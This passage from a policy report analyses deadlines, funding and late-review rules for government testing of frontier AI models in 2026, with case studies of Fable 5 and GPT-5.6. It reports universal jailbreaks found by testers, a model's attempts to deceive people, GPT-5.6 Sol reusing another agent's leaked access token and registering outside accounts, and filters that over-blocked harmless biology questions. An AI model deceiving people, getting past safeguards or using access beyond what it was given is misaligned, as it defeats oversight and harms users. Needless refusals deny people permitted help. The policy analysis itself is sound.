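The additions of August to October 2026 are more informative because the institute made them while the July incident had left it short of capacity, so spare time cannot explain them. Overload is also a poor explanation, because overloaded reviewers would ask applicants for more documents. The institute's staff ran the new experiments themselves and changed their own procedures. An accident is a better explanation than either spare time or overload.

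While CAISI was short of resources, the list of harms it covers shrank and its list of tasks grew. Elected politicians and their appointees decided both changes, so neither is much evidence of how reviewers respond to a heavy workload. Two institutes with a handful of changes each are too few to rule out either scarcity or political decisions as the explanation, and neither institute publishes the hours it spends on each model.

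Outside testing can also narrow for reasons unrelated to staff. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to press reports summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended the request as the policy for every new frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. In the meantime it could have tested the released models like any other customer, but probably not with their cyber filters switched off.

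### How broad review should be

The US government's June 2026 order takes the narrowest position in this dispute, covering only models' cyber abilities. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take the broadest in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They want licensed outside bodies to examine AI systems in actual use, including the everyday harms that tests of the underlying model miss. They argue that safety depends on how a system interacts with its users, its data and the organisation around it, so a good result for a model does not show that a product built on it is safe. Two of them work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluation.

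The proposal calls for outside review of only some uses of AI. For example, a model might need review when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Lawmakers would set the criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm is and whether people can contest a decision. Reviewers could not add risks of their own, which directly guards against scope creep.

Under another of the proposal's rules, a finding would apply only to one version of a system in one use, so reviewers would have to look again after an update. A model with 20 high-risk uses and four updates a year would need 80 reviews a year, which would take an evaluator that manages a dozen a year almost seven years. Reviewers could reuse much of the work from one version to the next, and the proposal spreads it over many organisations, but it would still require far more evaluators than there are now.

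Most of the laws that Kalkar and colleagues survey are narrower in scope. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require licensed reviewers to check every six months whether developers are controlling such risks. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official recognition as verifiers but does not require companies to use them. An earlier federal draft would have made CAISI the main licensing authority, adding to its responsibilities.

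The case for a cyber-only order is that hacking is the ability evaluators can measure best and the one that recently jumped. A small team with a few days of access may be able to test one subject well but not five. But narrow tests can miss other problems. In the July incident, the score on the hacking task alone would not have revealed the model's attempts to deceive people. Staff found them by reading the transcripts after a security alarm, so even a review limited to cyber abilities needs people with time to look at how a model got its result.

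The case for broader reviews is strongest when someone other than the developer is making the decision. An employer choosing a hiring tool, or a hospital choosing a diagnostic one, could act on a review of that tool in that setting. The same tests would rarely change whether a developer releases the underlying model, and adding them to a one-week review before release would leave less time for tests that could affect that decision.

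Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also widen UK AISI's role by having it help build a British industry of AI testing firms and help define what those firms must show before they can test systems for critical infrastructure. They accept that this needs a deliberate political decision, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff, for example by turning the institute into a research funder. The institute has already taken on some of that role. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had chosen 60 research projects to fund, and total funding from the institute and its partners had reached £27 million.

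## Deadlines, fees and missed-deadline rules for AI reviews

A broad review needs more time and money than a narrow one, but few AI laws guarantee evaluators time or funding. The rules and proposals of 2026 differ in how long an evaluator gets with a model and who pays for the work. Most have no clear rule for what happens if the evaluator misses the deadline. OpenAI has proposed one that would let the developer release the model anyway.

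### The American 30-day window

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on testing advanced AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold the government sets through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

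A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which get the model early partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A developer that offers only one week is still within the arrangement. The period ends when the partners get the model, but government testers could keep working if the public release comes later.

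An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Thirty testers working on one AI model throughout would have about 1,920 person-days in a 90-day window, 630 in 30 days and 300 in 14. In the queueing section's illustrative model, their chance of finding a flaw that takes 300 person-days on average to find is nearly 100% in 90 days, 88% in 30 and 63% in 14. For a flaw that takes 3,000 person-days, the chances are 47%, 19% and 10%. On these figures, the cut from 90 days to 30 mostly reduced the chance of finding the hardest flaws.

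The order adds no money for testing, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever funds Congress gives them. It has no rule for evaluations that run late, and it rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Under its terms, a developer can release its model when the 30 days end, whether or not the testers have finished.

In practice, the government soon held models back by other means. In mid-June, an export-control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the order in effect makes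 approval compulsory.

If that reading is right, the missed-deadline rule that matters is unwritten. Officials could hold a model for months after the 30 days, or let it go on the first day. Developers cannot plan around that, nor can evaluators count on getting more time.

### What is known about the testing framework

The White House finished its AI framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. On 4 August officials met representatives of more than ten companies to go through the framework. According to 高, it covers only closed models, whose files stay with the developer, and only the companies at the meeting received the details. The White House had not yet put any one department or official in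 charge.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI, which lost access to new American models for 17 days in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Trump administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between them.

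Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the 30 days start when the government first gets a model or when the developer has supplied everything the testers need. In the permit systems for reactors, chemicals and housing, the starting point often mattered as much as the deadline.

Excluding open models saves evaluators some work, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open model if a problem is found after release.

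### The European benchmark and the state laws

The European Union's code of practice sets 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, as a standard for how long testing should last, so a developer that rushes its testers falls short of it. The American window is nearly the same length, but it caps the time evaluators get before a model moves on to other users, so a developer that gives the government three days breaks no rule.

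Developers sign the code voluntarily, to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Recent outside tests have been shorter than the benchmark, but this does not prove that developers missed it, because their own staff can do some of the testing.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Their dates do not depend on product launches, so a late audit delays only the report, and auditors are not under pressure to finish before a launch. A yearly schedule suits subjects that change slowly, such as how a company governs itself, but it suits individual models less well because a model can be released and withdrawn between two audits.

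California does not require developers to use the verifiers it recognises, so no company will have to wait for one. But the scheme may lead to few reviews unless customers or insurers start asking for verified models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal text. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the reports first.

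The bill would give the job of running this system to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office exists only as one line in the definitions. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the office would have to:

- set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- write the rules for licensing verifiers
- define which changes to a model or framework count as significant
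- set up a channel for reporting safety incidents
- set up another for developers' confidential reports on catastrophic risk.

If five developers met both size tests, the office would normally receive 20 quarterly risk summaries, 10 verifier reports and 5 audits a year, as well as incident reports. Judging the verifiers' methods is harder than reading the reports, and the office would need specialists to do it.

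The July text authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. Its fee on developers may cover only the cost of keeping a register of them. The July text does not mention CAISI. An earlier draft, which gave the centre most of these duties, would have authorised $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than the ordinary federal scale.

An understaffed office would delay the whole system. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the office first licensed one with room for new clients. If the office wrote its rules on time and granted a licence the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. The first report could arrive six months later, and each month the office fell behind would push that date back by a month. The clause is sensible because developers cannot hire verifiers until some are available,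 but it also means that a slow office leaves the public without reviews at no loss to the developers.

The bill would also give verifiers a reason to recommend more fixes. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to carry too much risk, unless it could show that it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Listing one more weakness takes a verifier little effort, while leaving one out could put it out of business. Verifiers would therefore tend to write long lists of recommendations, whether they were busy or idle. The statute would thus create the lopsided blame that Mashaw described. Because the rule also punishes careless approvals, Congress might keep it and require verifiers to rank their recommendations by importance.

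Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version sets no binding federal safety standards but still relies on independent verifiers. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two newer bills would go further. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

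Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would do the assessments. If approval were late, the developer would have to wait, as makers of new chemicals have had to do in the United States since 2016. This rule would protect the public when the regulator is short of staff, but every shortage would also delay releases, including those of safe models. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator. Drug companies accepted user fees in 1992 for much the same reason.

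The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the developer uses them internally or releases them. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would use nearly all of a budget the size of CAISI's in 2026. Testing before internal use would also add reviews, because developers use some models they never sell. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

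The government could use those 18 months to hire and train new evaluators, who need time to learn the work, but only if the money arrives before the duties begin.

### OpenAI's rule for a late evaluator

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, proposes building up CAISI first, with permanent funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, Congress would require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response to them.

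CAISI would have to finish its review within a time limit set by law. If it could not do so for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI justifies the time limit by saying that reviews should not discourage "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. The limit also follows from the rest of the plan, because CAISI could not block a release even if it found a serious flaw, and it would be odd to let a slow review block one. Without a time limit, an underfunded centre could hold up every American developer, and officials who disliked a company could delay its models by leaving them unreviewed.

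In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the regime in OpenAI's plan "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because a developer would escape review when the evaluator was overloaded. She accepts as legitimate the plan's aim of avoiding a single government censor between a company and its customers. But she argues that for the worst risks, publishing findings and suing afterwards are weak substitutes for a power to stop a release, because neither undoes a catastrophe.

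Suppose CAISI has 30 testers, a window of 20 working days, and evaluations that take 300 person-days each. It can finish two evaluations in a window. If four models arrive together, it can evaluate two fully and let the other two be released with no findings, or it can give each model half the usual work. Halving the work would meet all four deadlines, and all four evaluations would count as complete under the law. But if a model had a flaw that takes 300 person-days to find on average, the chance of finding it would fall from 63% to 39%.

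The second choice would look better in the centre's records, so managers would probably prefer it. Patent examiners face a similar default, and they grant more patents when they have less time.

The rule would also weaken developers' interest in a well-staffed evaluator, because they could release a model without waiting for a late review. OpenAI does ask Congress for more funding and staff for CAISI, so it may have other reasons to want a strong evaluator, such as the credibility that a respected one would lend its models. Its plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That would give developers that want government customers a reason to get their reviews finished, but it would have little effect on those that sell mainly to the public.

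It would also matter when the review period started. If it started when CAISI first received a model, a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly or giving testers a poor connection. If it started only when the developer had supplied everything, CAISI could gain time by asking for another document, and it would have a strong reason to do so if it were overloaded and missing the deadline meant automatic release.

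OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns that Congress could override those laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods and staff. If the override came first, developers could for a time face neither working state rules nor a working federal evaluator.

### Anthropic's proposal

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. According to Khan, the government could block a model that failed the tests or reverse its release. 高 reports that Anthropic also opposes overriding state safety laws unless Congress passes an equally strong law.

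If the government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, a late review that finds a flaw a month after launch can still limit the harm. This power is of little use against an open model, or against damage that happens in the first few days. Officials may also hesitate longer to withdraw a model than to block its release, because withdrawal disrupts businesses that already depend on it.

### A limited extension

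Khan suggests two remedies for OpenAI's rule. Congress could match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it must do, or give a late evaluator a time-limited extension instead of automatic release.

In the example with four models, an extension of 20 working days would let CAISI evaluate all four at full depth. Two models would come out on time and two about a month later. CAISI would not need the extension when only one or two models arrived, so the delay would fall in the busiest months, when automatic release would let the most models go unreviewed.

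An extension still needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the developer can then release the model, the longest possible delay is known in advance, but a badly understaffed evaluator would still fail to review some models in time. If the developer has to keep waiting, the extension becomes an approval system like the MONITOR Act's.

Extensions can also become routine. Chemical companies almost always agreed to suspend the EPA's 90-day review period, so the deadline came to have little effect. Congress could guard against this by allowing only one extension per model and requiring CAISI to name any unfinished tests. Publishing each extension would also give outsiders a measure of the evaluator's workload, which no government institute now provides.

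As a compromise, the developer of a closed model could release it to a limited group of trusted partners during the extension, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June. The company would earn some revenue, and fewer people could misuse the model before the tests ended. Officials would have to choose the partners by published criteria, or the arrangement would favour well-connected customers.

### The terms side by side

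The table covers the measures in force and the main proposals. The FRONTIER Act entry follows the July text.

| Measure | Review and time allowed | Who pays | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Voluntary cyber testing for up to 30 days | Taxpayers, from existing budgets | On paper, the developer may release |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 working days for most serious risks | Developer | No deadline for the reviewer |
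| Illinois law, from 2028 | Yearly audit | Developer | No release depends on the audit |
| California law | Optional use of recognised verifiers | Developers that choose to use one | Nothing has to wait |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors hired by 31 December | Developer | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit, and a verifier's report at least every six months | Developer | A slow licensing office postpones the verifiers' reports |
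| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Unclear | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests before internal use or release, with most measures starting after 18 months | Mostly taxpayers | Unclear, though the government could order a halt |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI evaluation within a time set by law | Taxpayers | The developer may release without penalty |
| Anthropic's June plan | Government testing regime | Unclear | The government could still reverse a release |
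| Khan's alternative | As in OpenAI's plan | Taxpayers, with funding matched to the workload | The evaluator gets a limited extension |

### Public money

Government testers depend on money that Congress appropriates each year. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

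Appropriations do not rise when more models arrive, so reviews become slower or less thorough in a busy year. Hiring is also slow. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave to its semiconductor programme, but Khan points out that these would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap with industry. She expects that even with about $100 million a year, CAISI would run short of experts before computing power.

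Public money keeps an evaluator independent of the companies but leaves it dependent on politicians, who stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. A fixed budget discourages staff from adding tests, because every new test takes hours from another. But legislators can still add duties without funding them, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would.

### Company fees

Compulsory fees paid to the government could grow with the workload. If five developers split the cost of IFP's fully equipped CAISI equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the annual AI spending at which a developer counts as very large under the FRONTIER Act. The developers could easily afford it, and reviews would speed up if the fees paid for extra evaluators, as drug user fees did.

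Fees do less harm to independence when the amount does not depend on the result. AI evaluators would also have very few payers. If five developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the income, and a threat to stop paying would be serious. The law would therefore have to make the fees compulsory and set them by formula. Developers would probably still bargain for shorter deadlines and more meetings whenever Congress renewed the fees, as drug companies do.

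A flat fee would also give the evaluator's staff a reason to drop weak tests. Hourly billing would remove that reason, as it does at the NRC.

### Pooled funds

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. None of the three federal bills centres on this model. The closest proposal is from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who, according to 高, wants an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify developers' voluntary safety audits.

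With a pooled fund, an evaluator's next contract does not depend on whether the developer liked its last report. Khan recommends a similar safeguard for auditors, through independent selection and regular rotation. The industry as a whole could still press for a smaller fund, and an industry-backed body might choose evaluators known to be lenient.

The body could send evaluators to whichever developer was about to release a model, which would help with peaks in workload. But someone would have to set it up first, and rotating evaluators would have to learn how each new company works. Its effect on testing requirements would depend on the budget. If the fund had a fixed sum each year, its managers would have to choose between tests. If developers had to pay whatever the evaluators billed, the managers would have little reason to refuse an extra test.

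### Developers that hire their own reviewers

Letting each developer hire its own reviewer is the quickest way to start because it needs no public budget or new agency. Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord all rely on this approach. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can.

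Competition among verifiers helps only if they compete on quality, and a developer may prefer an undemanding one. The FRONTIER Act's July text would forbid any financial interest between a developer and its yearly auditor, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to go easy on the developer. The risk of losing a licence has the opposite effect, encouraging verifiers to make longer lists of recommendations. Which incentive is stronger would depend on how often the government revoked licences.

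Khan doubts that the United States needs private verifiers. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many cases for officials to handle, as with the security of cloud computing services. There are only about five leading AI developers, so government evaluators could do the work, and they might be faster to set up and harder to influence. She accepts that the number of reviews could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, so a mix of government and private reviewers may make sense. The choice also depends on how far people trust the government in power. CAISI's recent history suggests that government evaluators can lose their independence too.

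The White House accord is the first large test of direct hiring. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September, making commitments on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set dates for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

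The December deadline covers only the hiring, so the companies can meet it before any audit takes place. It also gives them 28 days to recruit from a very small pool. OpenAI and Anthropic already have agreements with outside evaluators and may only need to extend them. The other four may compete for the same few specialists, whom CAISI also needs.

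## Weighing rushed review against bloated review

Every rule for late reviews must balance the harm of missing a flaw against the harm of delaying a release. A simple formula with illustrative numbers shows how the best review length changes with staffing, deadlines and requirements.

### A formula for the length of a review

Suppose an AI model has a chance p of containing a serious flaw, which would do harm H if the developer released the model without fixing it. Reviewers need τ (tau) days on average to find such a flaw, so the chance that they miss it in t days of review is e^(−t/τ), the same curve as in the queueing examples. Each day of review delays the release at a cost of c.

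expected cost = pH·e^(−t/τ) + ct

Another day of review is worth adding as long as it removes more expected harm than it costs in delay. At day t, it removes (pH/τ)·e^(−t/τ). The best length is the point where this has fallen to c:

(pH/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = c

Solving for t gives the best length, t*:

t* = τ ln(pH/(cτ))

At that length, reviewers miss a share cτ/(pH) of flaws.

Suppose harm is measured in units of the harm from one day's delay, so that c = 1. Suppose also that p is 2%, H is 10,000 and τ is 10 days, the τ from the earlier example of 30 testers looking for a flaw that takes 300 person-days to find. The first day of review removes about 20 units of expected harm and adds one through delay. By day 30, another day removes only one unit, so the review should stop there, with 5% of flaws missed.

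| Review | Days | Flaws missed | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best length, τ = 10 | 30 | 5% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Capacity doubled, τ = 5 | 18 | 2.5% | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Capacity halved, τ = 20 | 46 | 10% | 20 | 46 | 66 |
| Ten days of useless questions added | 40 | 5% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| The same questions, but the review must end on day 30 | 30 | 14% | 27 | 30 | 57 |
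| Ten-day deadline | 10 | 37% | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| Ten-day deadline, capacity doubled | 10 | 14% | 27 | 10 | 37 |

Doubling capacity makes the review both shorter and more thorough, and halving it does the opposite. An understaffed evaluator will therefore look slow and careless even if it chooses the best length for its reviews.

Adding useless questions to a review delays it without finding more flaws. If the end date is fixed, those questions take time from the search for flaws, and the share of flaws missed nearly triples. Cutting the best review from 30 days to ten doubles the total loss from harm and delay, because the extra harm far outweighs the 20 days saved. A team with double the capacity could meet the ten-day deadline with a slightly lower total loss than the original team working for 30 days.

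Overshooting the best review length does less harm than falling short by the same amount. Running 15 days over adds about 7 units to the total, while stopping 15 days early adds about 20. When the best length is uncertain, this is a reason to err on the long side, provided the extra days go into searching.

Nobody has a good estimate of p or H, the least known numbers in the formula. The best review length depends on them only through a logarithm, which reduces the effect of errors. If H were ten times greater, the best review would take 53 days, and if it were ten times smaller, 7 days. An error in c has the same effect in the opposite direction. The range from 7 to 53 days covers most of the testing windows that governments and companies have argued over, so the formula cannot settle how long a window should be. Evaluators could measure τ more easily, by having a second team recheck the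 same AI model.

### Two AI models the US government held up

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with heavy safeguards against misuse. It released the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners as Mythos 5. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

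Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around them. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

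The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after about 19 days offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker AI models could find the software flaws that Fable had found through the bypass. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. A new filter blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

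If that account is right, most of the 19 days were needless delay. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have heard mainly one side.

Next, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. Officials feared that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use advanced AI models to find weaknesses in software, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

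OpenAI gave about 20 companies access on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

It is unclear whether the government approved each partner. Axios reported that it had, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. A White House official told Axios that companies need no permission and that the government had granted none.

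The 13 days between the limited and public releases may have been useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations had access from 3 June, 23 days before the limited release and 36 before the public one. With the illustrative numbers, the extra time cuts the share of missed flaws from 10% to 3% and the total cost from 43 units to just over 41. The benefit of the delay would barely have exceeded its cost, though each day cost less than a day of full delay because some customers already had the AI model. The card lists no findings by CAISI, so outsiders cannot tell what the government's own tests added.

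### Whether capacity or politics caused the delays

Politics explains the start of the Fable suspension better than reviewer capacity does. An investor's phone call set it off, and the government had taken part in testing before the release and could have objected then. Transformer describes the decision as the result of presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing for influence. Nolan adds that a dispute over Anthropic's Pentagon contract had already soured relations. CAISI's director was holding technical meetings at the time, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* attributes the decisions to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Bessent and the president's chief of staff.

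The GPT-5.6 case is more mixed. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the limited release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), so officials had time to test it. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it, which can take a long time if each agency has few specialists. CAISI also worked on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's safeguards in the same weeks, and a larger centre might have finished both sooner.

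The government also had no agreed procedure. Political infighting had delayed the June order for weeks, and both AI models arrived before agencies had finished the testing process the order called for. A bigger testing team could not have set the missing rules for who decides, on what evidence and by when.

Political disputes probably caused both delays, and a shortage of testers may have lengthened them. More capacity could still have helped indirectly, because a well-staffed evaluator could compare a reported bypass with what weaker AI models can do and tell officials within a day or two whether it added danger. That comparison was Anthropic's main argument for getting Fable back.

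Anthropic has since promised the government staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for their tests, and earlier access to Anthropic's strongest AI models. This would increase CAISI's capacity but also make it more dependent on a company it reviews.

### What a day's delay costs

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of delaying an AI model by a day, whereas faster drug reviews have been estimated to bring gains of up to $31 billion. As a rough calculation, a developer with revenue of $5 billion a year earns about $14 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each day's delay costs the developer about $1.4 million, and a 30-day review costs about $41 million, nearly three times CAISI's budget for 2026. Some of those sales would only be delayed, and others would go to a rival, which is a loss to the developer but not to society.

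Extra capacity looks cheap by comparison. Suppose doubling a $15 million budget doubles the speed of a team that reviews a dozen AI models a year. The extra money comes to $1.25 million per review and, in the illustration, saves the equivalent of 16.5 days' delay. The spending pays for itself if a day's delay costs more than about $76,000 and the harm stays at 10,000 times the cost of a day's delay. This holds only if reviewers' work determines how long the delay lasts, which it probably did not in June.

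One argument against delaying releases is that American developers are racing each other and increasingly capable Chinese open models. UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, so a 30-day hold uses up between a seventh and a quarter of it. But if developers train the next model while reviewers test the current one, every release comes a month later and the interval between releases stays the same, so the lead in what the public can use shrinks by one month in total rather than by a month with each release. It would keep shrinking only if reviews took longer than the interval between releases, or if they drew away staff whom developers needed for the next model.

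The loss also depends on whether rivals are delayed. Fable was offline for two weeks before OpenAI faced a similar limit, so competitors could sell their best models while Anthropic could not. Nolan calls the controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which had filed to go public. That looks too strong in hindsight, since Fable returned within three weeks and customers could use Anthropic's other models throughout.

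OpenAI makes a different argument, that delay keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems. It judges GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, each day of delay leaves some flaws unfixed, and c includes reduced safety as well as lost sales. The argument is weaker when selected defenders already have the AI model, as they did with GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. It also rests on OpenAI's own assessment, and the company expects the balance between defense and attack to shift as AI models improve at attacking.

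Excessive caution can harm users even when a release is on time, and turnaround times do not measure that harm. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Two months after the release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker AI model by about 85%. Until then, people asking about laboratory results or symptoms often got weaker answers.

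### Flaws that reviewers found late

The clearest case of a review running out of time is UK AISI's review of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test and took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the public got a final version whose effectiveness the institute had been unable to verify.

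UK AISI had more rounds of testing with GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in each one, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each reported method before launch, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway. It argues that an attacker needs many successful steps to do severe harm, and that monitoring and account bans make each step harder.

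OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark at first and none after further fixes. UK AISI's testers still found others. They had help that a real attacker lacks, including the exact wording of the safety policy and live feedback from the filters, so the hours they spent understate the effort an outsider would need.

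These cases suggest that τ is well under a day for jailbreaks, at least for skilled testers with good access. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some AI models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but that testers eventually broke every system they tried. If jailbreaks were the only concern, τ were one day and the other numbers stayed the same, the best review would take about five days and miss 0.5% of jailbreaks. A short window is therefore long enough to find jailbreaks, but fixing one leaves others.

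The formula assumes that finding a flaw removes all its harm. Let f be the share of expected harm that a review can actually prevent. The best length becomes:

t* = τ ln(f·pH/(cτ))

If f is one half, the best review length falls from 30 days to 23. The total cost rises from 40 units to 133, mostly because of harm that no review could prevent. When findings achieve less, reviewers should spend less time looking for them, and that effort should go into better safeguards and monitoring.

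A review can miss a flaw without being rushed. Fable's testers had thousands of hours and still missed a bypass, narrow by Anthropic's account, that Amazon found within about two days of the release. Amazon's researchers may have tried something the testers had not. If so, a second team with new ideas would have helped more than extra days for the first.

Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew an AI model over any narrow bypass, developers could not release any models. Davies's results support this, since every system tested so far has had a bypass. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are therefore drafting a severity scale. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if weaker AI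 models can do what it allows. A common scale could prevent needless suspensions, but the companies drafting it would also be judged by it.

UK AISI found a more serious problem only after release. The July incident happened seven weeks after Mythos 5 was released and less than three weeks after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out two of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI describes one case in which Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside internet services. The GPT-5.6 system card had already reported that the model rarely went beyond what users asked in coding tasks, but did so more often than GPT-5.5.

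A longer review of the same kind would probably have missed this, because it took a different test to bring out the behaviour. Only the GPT-5.5 case and Apollo Research's decision to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 clearly involve too little time. UK AISI's computing experiments are still better evidence than any of these cases that limited testing misses abilities.

### How far the evidence from drugs and permits carries over

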